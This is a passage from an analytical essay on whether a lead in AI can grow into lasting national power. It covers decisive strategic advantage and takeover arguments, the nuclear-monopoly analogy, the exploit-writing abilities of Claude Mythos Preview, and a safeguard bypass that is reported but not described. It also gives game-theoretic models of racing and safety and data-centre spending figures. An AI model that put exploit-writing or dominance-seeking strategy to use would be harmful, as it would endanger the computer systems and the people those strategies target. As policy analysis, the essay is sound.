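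A shortage of chips for experiments would slow a lab that relied on better algorithms alone, which would keep s low. But it would also make progress depend more on who owns the chips, and the United States has many more than China. The gap between them could then grow for as long as the American hardware advantage kept growing, even without an intelligence explosion.

Based on evidence from 2026, λ<sub>x</sub> is probably still negative but likely rising. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, the human share of the work could shrink quickly, and estimates of λ<sub>x</sub> from 2026 would no longer be reliable. A follower a few months behind could then have very little time to learn which kind of competition it was in.

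## Can a lead be turned into lasting power?

A country could have a large and growing lead in AI and still be unable to make others obey it. Premise 4 is that the leader can turn its lead into lasting power before rivals respond. The extreme form of this power is the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Tom Davidson quotes the definition in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which requires an actor to have "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A government that could take over the world but chose not to would meet this definition, because it concerns what the actor could do. Being the richest and best armed would not be enough.

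Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, describes in his *2025 letter* two ways believers in superintelligence expect it to give its owner a lasting advantage. It might cripple an adversary's command systems through cyberattacks, or improve itself until its owner's scientific lead was insurmountable. Wang doubts that either would be decisive quickly enough, because he expects Chinese labs to follow American ones closely.

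### Can gradual progress produce a takeover?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that gradual AI progress might be enough to give one actor a decisive lead, though many people assume this would take a sudden jump. He accepted his opponents' assumption that many projects would compete and that progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 times that speed, a 3-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and at 100 times, a lead of under four months should be enough.

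No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, though Britain tried to stop its inventions from leaving. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep secrets better than a whole economy, and would need to keep them for only a few years. A company that hoards its discoveries can still use everything its competitors publish, so it can lead without being more inventive than the rest of the world combined. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that some project would get far enough ahead.

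Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose forecast Kokotajlo had borrowed, objected in the comments that a single project would need an implausible share of the world's resources. He argued that if compute decides who wins, much of the world's spending will go to compute, and a project with more of it than everyone else would in effect be a coalition of states. A project only somewhat larger than each competitor could win if size mattered enormously, but then investors would have made a huge mistake by not putting more money into one project.

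In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument after finding a different error. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project is three years ahead at the speed of the Industrial Revolution, and then the whole field speeds up tenfold. If competitors have to make every discovery themselves, they stay three years behind, and the lead grows to 30 years of progress at the old speed. But if most of the speed-up comes from published discoveries, the leader's stock of secret discoveries hardly grows. The lead still equals only three years of progress at the old speed, which competitors can now make in under four months.

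By the same arithmetic, a seven-month lead would equal a 30-year lead in the Industrial Revolution only if progress were about 50 times as fast as it was then and the follower were still seven months behind. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research when progress began to speed up could probably get that far ahead. He expected such a company to take over its own government by lobbying and other means rather than fight it. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. The argument is therefore stronger for states than for companies.

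### Davidson's argument from economic growth

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, simply by outgrowing everyone else. In the Forethought essay, Davidson starts from the idea that AI and robots would let an economy turn output into more labour, which then produces more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t)

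where Y<sub>0</sub> is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that a leader has 60% of the world's output, the other countries together have 40%, and k is 1/600:

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
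| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

In the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite after ten years, so it can describe a real economy only until energy, materials or ideas run short. If both sides instead grew exponentially at the same rate, the leader's share would stay at 60%. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

Countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so a leader can outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of the world's output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise that to about 70%, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A quarter can't rise eightfold, so the comparison works only if it is applied to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving America 73% of the total. The United States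 and its allies already have more than half between them, but their bloc could later split. Once 51 of 100 equal partners have outgrown the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25.

The leader would also have to give up a lot of trade, and no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. But the losses might be uneven. An American economy that depended on AI would suffer badly without Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips.

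Davidson's main reservation is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. He expects American AI to show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, leaving Germany with the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that American companies badly wanted to make. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

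A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would become rare once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. That might protect research, but a customer could still take apart a robot to learn its design.

A temporary economic lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes. Only about a billionth of it reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of the world's output might claim 90% of the solar system and keep that share after others caught up in technology. It is unclear whether the country could take more than its share, since other countries would see what was happening.

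Davidson also considers a single company that has a brief monopoly on the best AI, buys $1 trillion of machinery, and has nine months before competitors catch up. To exceed the rest of the world's $400 trillion of physical capital, its machinery would have to double every month (2<sup>9</sup> = 512). Davidson estimates about one doubling a year just after AGI, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion. In a later note, he says faster doubling is more plausible if a software intelligence explosion comes first.

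Like Sytsma's model, the essay leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. If growth takes ten years, rivals have that long to act, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the 49 months in between, only the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city. This monopoly did not give it lasting dominance, or even stop its rival from expanding. Communists backed by Moscow took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded by flying in food and coal.

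The United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into lasting power, partly because it had very few bombs. According to declassified American figures, it had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. A few dozen could have done terrible damage to Soviet cities but might not have stopped the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe. American leaders were also reluctant to use the bomb again. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted, but President Truman did not adopt the idea. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists were copying the weapon, though Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union needed four more years even with spies inside the Manhattan Project.

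A follower that only wants to deter an attack doesn't have to catch up with the leader. In 1955, six years after the first Soviet nuclear test, the United States still had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but the Soviet arsenal was large enough to do severe damage in retaliation for an attack.

AI is easier to produce in quantity than bombs were, so a leader with most of the world's chips could run many copies of a finished model from the first day. But rivals also copy AI faster. Chinese models have recently followed American ones within 4 to 14 months, and stealing a model's weights could shorten that to days, because the stolen file would run on chips China already has. The Soviet Union, by contrast, still had to build reactors and plutonium plants after its spies had reported. Arbel and Tokson think AI models in private companies' networked data centres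 are easier to steal than nuclear secrets in classified facilities. Even without stealing weights, three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Reluctance might restrain an AI leader less, because AI can be used in small steps that nobody would compare to bombing a city, such as breaking into one network or helping design one better drone. But disarming a nuclear rival would be much riskier than anything the United States could have tried in 1947, when no other country had the bomb. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked, so even a very advanced AI might be unable to disable them. A state that feared losing its deterrent might also strike first.

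The biggest difference between AI and the atomic bomb favours the winner-take-all view. An atomic bomb didn't help anyone design the next one or make its owner richer, whereas AI may do both. If AI research sped up enough, whoever held a monopoly for a few months could make more progress than the United States did in its four years as the only nuclear power. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence against dominance through one decisive weapon, but weak evidence about a technology that could speed up research and economic growth.

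### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a nearly exclusive capability in April 2026. Its Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control of a computer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

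Outside evidence supports much of what Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview, a model it sells. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found the model 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range from 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks test how well models write exploits, and the evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations had also begun to spend much more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

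Anthropic restricted access to the model instead of selling it openly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. The aim was to fix as many flaws as possible before attackers had anything similar.

Claude Mythos Preview's lead over other American companies' models was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well in British government tests roughly three weeks later, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview. In UK AISI's tests, a newer version completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and broke into a network that no model had beaten before. By July, four publicly released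 American models had completed the company network simulation at least once, UK AISI and CAISI reported.

Chinese companies took longer. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat the best public American models on one benchmark, CyberGym. That result means less because Epoch AI had already judged scores on CyberGym to be close to the maximum. GLM-5.3 scored below those models on a harder test of writing exploits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues acknowledged in September that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which benefits from alarm about Chinese models, but they were also admitting that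 their employer's lead in this skill had lasted about five months.

In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight Chinese model from October matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. The gap of four or five months is about what the institute had measured in July, so an unusually large American advance did not produce an unusually long lead.

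Anthropic and the United States mostly gained protection in those months. Partners found more than 10,000 flaws. Fixing them helps everyone who uses the software, including people in China, so this use of the model did little to increase American power over anyone. A government could instead have kept the flaws secret and used them for attacks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. The results of those operations are not public, which seriously limits how well Mythos can serve as a test of premise 4. But secret flaws lose value as other people's models find the same ones.

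The US government also found that it could cut off its allies' access to the technology. On 12 June it banned all foreign nationals from using the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those who worked for American companies. Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, and the European Union lost access to Mythos days after being offered it. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept access to the older Preview. The government lifted the ban on 30 June.

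The ban showed real power over allies and customers, who depended on American models, but not over China, which had never relied on Mythos. It also encouraged the allies to look for alternatives, and a similar threat would probably have the same effect.

### Competition without a finish line

People who hold the gradual view doubt that any one capability will decide the contest. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, that several races are going on at once, with no single finish line or victor. He thinks neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in technology. If he is right, a country could lead in the best models but trail in robots or sales abroad, and there would be no obvious way to judge who is ahead overall.

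Arbel and Tokson argue that to win a military race permanently, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten it with annihilation. Otherwise, the rival could still catch up. They think politicians who want such a war should say so openly.

Wang thinks the United States and China need to "win the AI future", which includes getting people to use AI as well as building good models. He wants America to build more power plants, revive its manufacturing and help companies put AI to work. He worries that Americans may use AI to produce more presentations and lawsuits while China uses it to produce more drones and munitions. This contrast is a bit too simple, since American companies also make weapons with AI and Chinese office workers use chatbots. But it explains how a country with slightly worse models could become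 more powerful.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that great powers rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, and that inventing it first matters much less. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, the most advanced new industry, but the United States became the leading economy, largely by using machine tools and standardised parts in one industry after another. Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, where companies put computers to wider use. Ding attributes the difference mostly to education, because countries that trained many ordinary engineers adopted new technology fastest.

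None of the three industrial revolutions fits the idea that the first country to master a technology wins everything. But three is a small number of cases to generalize from, and these countries also differed in many other ways.

### Adoption in China and the United States

In August 2025 China's State Council published the "AI+" initiative, an official plan for AI adoption. It aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. A phone with a built-in assistant and a factory run by AI agents could both count, so China might meet these targets without its economy changing much. Wang advises taking such targets "seriously and not literally".

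Estimates of how many people in China use generative AI differ. China's official internet information centre counted 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Microsoft estimated that about 16% of people in China used it in the second half of that year, compared with 28% in the United States and more than 60% in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. Microsoft has little data on what people do with Chinese apps, so its figure for China may be too low. The official count does not distinguish people who tried a chatbot a few times from people who work with one all day.

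Companies adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau found that about one American firm in ten was using AI to produce goods or services in the autumn of 2025. These numbers are more than a year old and are certainly higher now. They do not indicate that China was ahead in general use, and the Emirates' position near the top suggests that the number of users is a poor measure of power.

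Ding's theory might also fit AI badly. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because people had to redesign buildings and learn new jobs. A very capable AI could do much of the work of adapting to it, by studying how a company operates, writing the software to connect its systems and teaching the staff. A country with better AI would then adopt it faster, and a head start of a year could matter more than a good supply of engineers. Davidson's robots in German factories are an example of fast adoption, though most of the benefit there goes to Germany.

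Some obstacles would remain. A hospital cannot let AI prescribe drugs until the law allows it, however well the AI explains itself, and Wang complains that American labs have hardly thought about the legal reforms they will need. Adoption also takes compute, so if AI made everything else about adoption easy, the supply of chips to run it would become the main limit. The American advantage in compute would then matter more in Ding's contest over adoption than in the contest for the best model.

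### Countries with little compute

Competition between the United States and China could stay close while most other countries fell far behind both. Kokotajlo observes that no single country took over the world in the nineteenth century because the great powers held each other in check. Those same powers still divided up most of Africa and much of Asia, so the balance between them did not protect the people who lived there.

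Davidson's equation gives a similar result. Suppose two blocs each have 40% of the world's output and the remaining countries have 20%, with no trade or copying between the three groups and k set to 1/400. After nine years the blocs are still equal, but the remaining countries' share has fallen to about 4%. Trade and copying would reduce the gap, as they would for a single leader.

AI computing is already more concentrated than that. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI figure of roughly 90% for the United States and China together, although Epoch AI's newer method gives about 82%. AI policy aims to capture the benefits of AI and minimise the risks, but Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy for "middle powers", told 80,000 Hours that countries without frontier models will by default get the opposite. For instance, a country can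 suffer from AI-assisted hacking without having the tools to defend itself. European politicians made this complaint in the spring of 2026, when the EU had no access to Mythos. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes a researcher who thought Anthropic preferred testers with a proven record, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

After the June ban, several European politicians called for AI that no foreign government could shut off. The European Commission had just proposed to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. That is growth of 17 to 25% a year, far slower than the recent growth of the largest AI sites. Nolan reports that the Commission has not settled who will pay for its wider technology plan, which needs about €422 billion.

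Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, favors building smaller, more efficient models and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth an all-out race. Her approach makes most sense if small models remain good enough for most work. It would help less against an attacker using the best model available.

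The cheapest option is to download a Chinese open-weight model. A country that does this gets a model four or five months behind the best hacking models, and nobody can switch its copy off. But the country depends on companies like Moonshot continuing to publish their weights, and it can run only as many copies as its chips can support. Most of those chips are American designs, and some countries now need the US government's permission to buy them.

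## Why build quickly?

A company or country can have good reasons to build data centres quickly even if no lead in AI is permanent. It may hope to discourage rivals from building, or it may fear turning customers away. How much haste these reasons justify depends largely on whether the competition is winner-take-all.

### Building to keep rivals out

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1977 how an established firm might use capacity as a threat. The firm builds more than it needs so that it could flood the market if a newcomer appeared, and the newcomer stays away. Avinash Dixit pointed out in 1980 that the newcomer must have reason to believe the threat, because once the newcomer has entered, the established firm will do whatever is most profitable.

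Building early deters rivals only if the builder cannot undo the investment, and if rivals see it and respond by building less. Suppose a unit of AI computing costs $10 to supply, with $7 going on chips and buildings and $3 on electricity and staff, and a new competitor would push the price down to $5. A company that has already built would keep selling, because $5 still covers its $3 running costs. The newcomer would have to spend $10 to earn $5, so it doesn't build. But if the first company could resell its chips and buildings for what it paid, it would do better to sell them and leave the market, and the newcomer could expect to have the customers to itself.

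Competitors can easily see this spending because the largest companies report it every quarter. Much of it is also hard to undo. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the end of September Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations. But computing capacity does little to deter a competitor if the owner will rent it to that competitor, as SpaceXAI did when it leased chips to Anthropic.

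There is no sign that the biggest companies have held back. All four raised their plans for 2026 during the year:

| Company | Planned 2026 capital spending, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion |
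| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's October figure was $5 billion lower than its July figure, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. These figures cannot show whether the spending discouraged smaller firms from trying.

Governments have had no more success. Y. Tony Yang, a professor at George Washington University, writes in Asia Times that American export controls slowed China at the frontier but also set off a national push for Chinese-made chips. In 2025 those chips had about 41% of China's AI chip market, where Nvidia once had 90% or more. Chinese companies do spend much less than American ones. Alibaba, the most ambitious Chinese investor in AI, has committed about $53 billion over three years, while Amazon spent $79 billion on all its projects in the third quarter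 of 2026 alone. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A shortage of chips and a preference for putting existing AI to use explain this as well as successful deterrence would.

### The value of waiting

Dixit later argued for delay in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), written with Robert Pindyck. A company that makes an investment it can't undo gives up the chance to learn more first. Suppose a site costs $10 billion, and a year from now it will turn out to be worth either $16 billion or $6 billion, with equal chances. Its average value is $11 billion, so building now earns $1 billion on average. A company that waits and builds only if the site proves to be worth $16 billion earns $6 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, or $3 billion on average. Waiting is better unless the delay costs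 more than $2 billion.

Building too early wastes far more money on chips than on buildings. Google put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went into data centres, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years. If the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site divides the same way, the equipment costs about $25 billion and the rest $13 billion. Assuming each loses value evenly, the equipment loses $4.1 billion a year over six years, and the building loses less than $0.7 billion a year over 20 years. A finished site that stands unused for a year wastes about six times as much on equipment as on the building. The six-year life is an accounting estimate, and chips can become uncompetitive sooner when better ones arrive.

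A cautious company would secure land, power and buildings early and buy its chips as late as it could. This also fits the order of construction, since power lines take years to build and chips are installed last. But buying too many chips is easier to correct than building a data centre in the wrong place, because the company can buy fewer chips the next year but may be stuck with the data centre for decades.

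Competition makes waiting less attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how the prospect of coming second "compresses the value of waiting" when the winner gains a large advantage. In the example above, the company could easily lose more than $2 billion if a rival took the site's best customers during the year of delay.

### One prize or a share of it

How much a company loses by coming second depends on how the prize is divided. Suppose two companies are competing for $100 billion, each plans to spend $40 billion, and one considers spending another $4 billion on early capacity. If whoever is first takes the whole prize, and we assume that the bigger spender gets there first and that equal spending gives each an even chance, the extra $4 billion raises that company's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. If customers instead divide their business in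 proportion to capacity, the extra spending buys only a slightly larger share.

| Who gets the $100 billion | Expected prize after spending $40 billion | Expected prize after spending $44 billion | Net gain from the extra $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first to arrive | $50 billion | $100 billion | $46 billion |
| Both, in proportion to capacity | $50 billion | $52.4 billion | −$1.6 billion |

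A data centre that is an excellent investment in a winner-take-all contest would lose money in a gradual one. But both companies can make this calculation, so when the winner takes everything, neither would stop at $40 billion if the other could spend slightly more. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the loser does not get its money back. In equilibrium, each company spends an unpredictable amount between zero and $100 billion, and together they spend the whole prize on average.

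With a shared prize, a company that spends x against a rival's y earns

100x / (x + y) − x

A company gains by spending more until 100y / (x + y)<sup>2</sup> falls to 1. If both companies reason this way, each spends $25 billion and makes a profit of $25 billion, so together they spend half of the prize instead of all of it.

As more companies compete, total spending in the two contests becomes more similar. With n equal companies, total spending on a shared prize is (n − 1)/n of its value, so four companies would spend $75 billion on a $100 billion prize. Heavy spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft is therefore weak evidence that any of them believes in a single prize. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in what Amazon or Google told investors about the third quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted that its cloud business would have a trillion dollars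 of annual revenue in five to ten years.

The prize in the example is also fixed, so all spending beyond the minimum needed to serve customers is waste. In reality, new data centres serve people who would otherwise go without. But a company that wrongly expects one winner to take the whole prize can still lose a lot. If both companies spend $50 billion to be first and then split the customers evenly, each breaks even instead of making $25 billion.

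### Two games between states

Governments also weigh the risk that hurried development might cause a disaster that harms both sides. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reduce the contest to a choice between steady and accelerated development in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, December 2025). They assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. A country that stays steady while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or war.

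For illustration, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 25%. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Shared cost c | This country's choice | If the rival is steady | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Steady | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Accelerated | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | Steady | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both stayed steady. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise of restraint gives little assurance because each side gains by breaking it. When the cost is 30, a country that expects its rival to stay steady does best by staying steady too. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that holds back alone gets 10 instead of 30.

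That second outcome remains possible however severe the disaster, because the cautious country suffers from the other's disaster too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker result with a different model, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe is.

The contest is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game when the left side is smaller. With these numbers the left side is 20. Greater agreement about the dangers could raise c above that. A smaller reward for speed would also change the game. If accelerating improved a country's chances only slightly, so that x was 40%, the left side would fall to 8. If the second country soon got most of the benefits, so that B was 70, it would fall to 7.5. Restraint would then be stable even at a cost of 10. Anyone who doubts that a lead widens by itself or turns into lasting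 power should expect B to be fairly close to A, and so has less reason to think that the two countries are trapped.

Restraint also becomes harder to keep up as AGI seems nearer, which is when the dangers are most pressing. In another version of the model, the countries collect some return from ordinary AI progress in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose the cost is still 10, each country sticks to one pace throughout, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round. Restraint is then stable if steady development returns at least 1.1 more per round than breaking away would. With a 50% chance, the difference has to be at least 10.

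Officials' beliefs about what AGI offers may matter as much as what it actually offers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six exercises in which participants advised an American president. The scenario began with intelligence that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. The participants did not face the consequences of their advice, but they all had the same scenario, so their disagreement came largely from what they assumed about AGI.

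Abraham and colleagues stress that in every version of their model, a country will accelerate if it believes its rival will. Restraint therefore requires some way to check what the other side is doing. The model treats the two countries as identical and leaves out any advantage in going second, such as copying the leader cheaply. It also assumes that neither country's choice affects the other's, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If American acceleration always caused Chinese acceleration, then at a cost of 10 America would get 60 by holding back and 50 by accelerating, so holding back would be in its own interest.

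Governments can also slow a rival instead of speeding up. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models this option and finds that the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Repeated play makes this outcome worse in Root's model but can help in the RAND study, so it would be unwise to count on repeated dealings to build trust. In both studies, a shared danger could create an opening for cooperation.

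### Safety in a close race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects the care that teams take. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

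Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to choose a safety level at least Δ lower than the leader's, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It has no reason to cut corners as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader picks the highest safety level that keeps the second team from overtaking. This level is s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the lead and e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means 90%. At e = 0.5, the leader takes every precaution with a lead of 0.5, but a lead of 0.1 still leaves an 80% chance of disaster. These percentages come from the model's simple scale and aren't predictions about real AI, but the model is useful for showing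 that a team with a close rival gives up more safety.

Knowing more about competitors can make the race more dangerous. In a model with two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, even its own. It is 67% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities, because teams that find they are close in capability cut back on safety. With five teams, the chances are 80% and 83%.

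Other kinds of information can make stopping easier. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought such a pause would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position. Each can keep improving its technology or stop for good, and every advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If another year of progress would raise a firm's profits by 8% while its rival stood still, the firm has reason to continue only while the yearly risk of disaster is below 8%. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past that point.

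If news of a stop travels slowly enough, the firms may race until disaster strikes, because each would like to stop only after confirming that its rival has. They may also do so if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Armstrong and colleagues warn about information on how close rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh's result concerns information on whether rivals have stopped. An inspection scheme that confirmed a pause without revealing each side's progress would fit both models.

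Armstrong and colleagues' formula also supports an argument for building quickly. A leader far enough ahead can take every precaution, so an American lead might allow time to make AI safe. But the lead in the formula is over the nearest competitor, who may be in the same country. OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview in British tests within about three weeks, so a lead of several months over China gave Anthropic little room to slow down alone. American companies could use such a lead for caution only if they slowed down together or their government made them slow down. In the model, capabilities are also assigned at random, so getting ahead doesn't require sacrificing safety. A real country that cut corners to build its lead would already have taken some of the risk that the lead was supposed to reduce.

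### Spending and debt in 2026

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the four companies plan to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times what they spent two years earlier. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before. Until recently they could pay for most of this spending out of their profits. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

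As a result, borrowing pays for a larger share of the spending. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount. That equals about 40% of the four companies' capital spending, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same firms. The Bank puts the cloud companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

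An off-balance-sheet commitment is a promise to pay that does not appear among a company's debts. Meta, for example, owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It has agreed to provide the same share of the funding and then rent the buildings, from 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. Other investors provide the rest and rely on Meta's rent to get their money back.

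The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that AI investment is supporting world growth through financing that is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, for instance, a chipmaker invests in a company that uses the money to buy its chips, so both firms suffer if demand falls. The Bank thinks such links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another. It also suggests the scale of borrowing may be pushing up interest rates around the world. In the week before the warning, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value and recovered only part of it.

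### The fear of building too little

Executives mostly argue that a shortage of capacity would be worse than a surplus. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, explained the company's early spending by saying, "By the time you need it, it’s too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). Jassy told investors that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity was not arriving that slowly.

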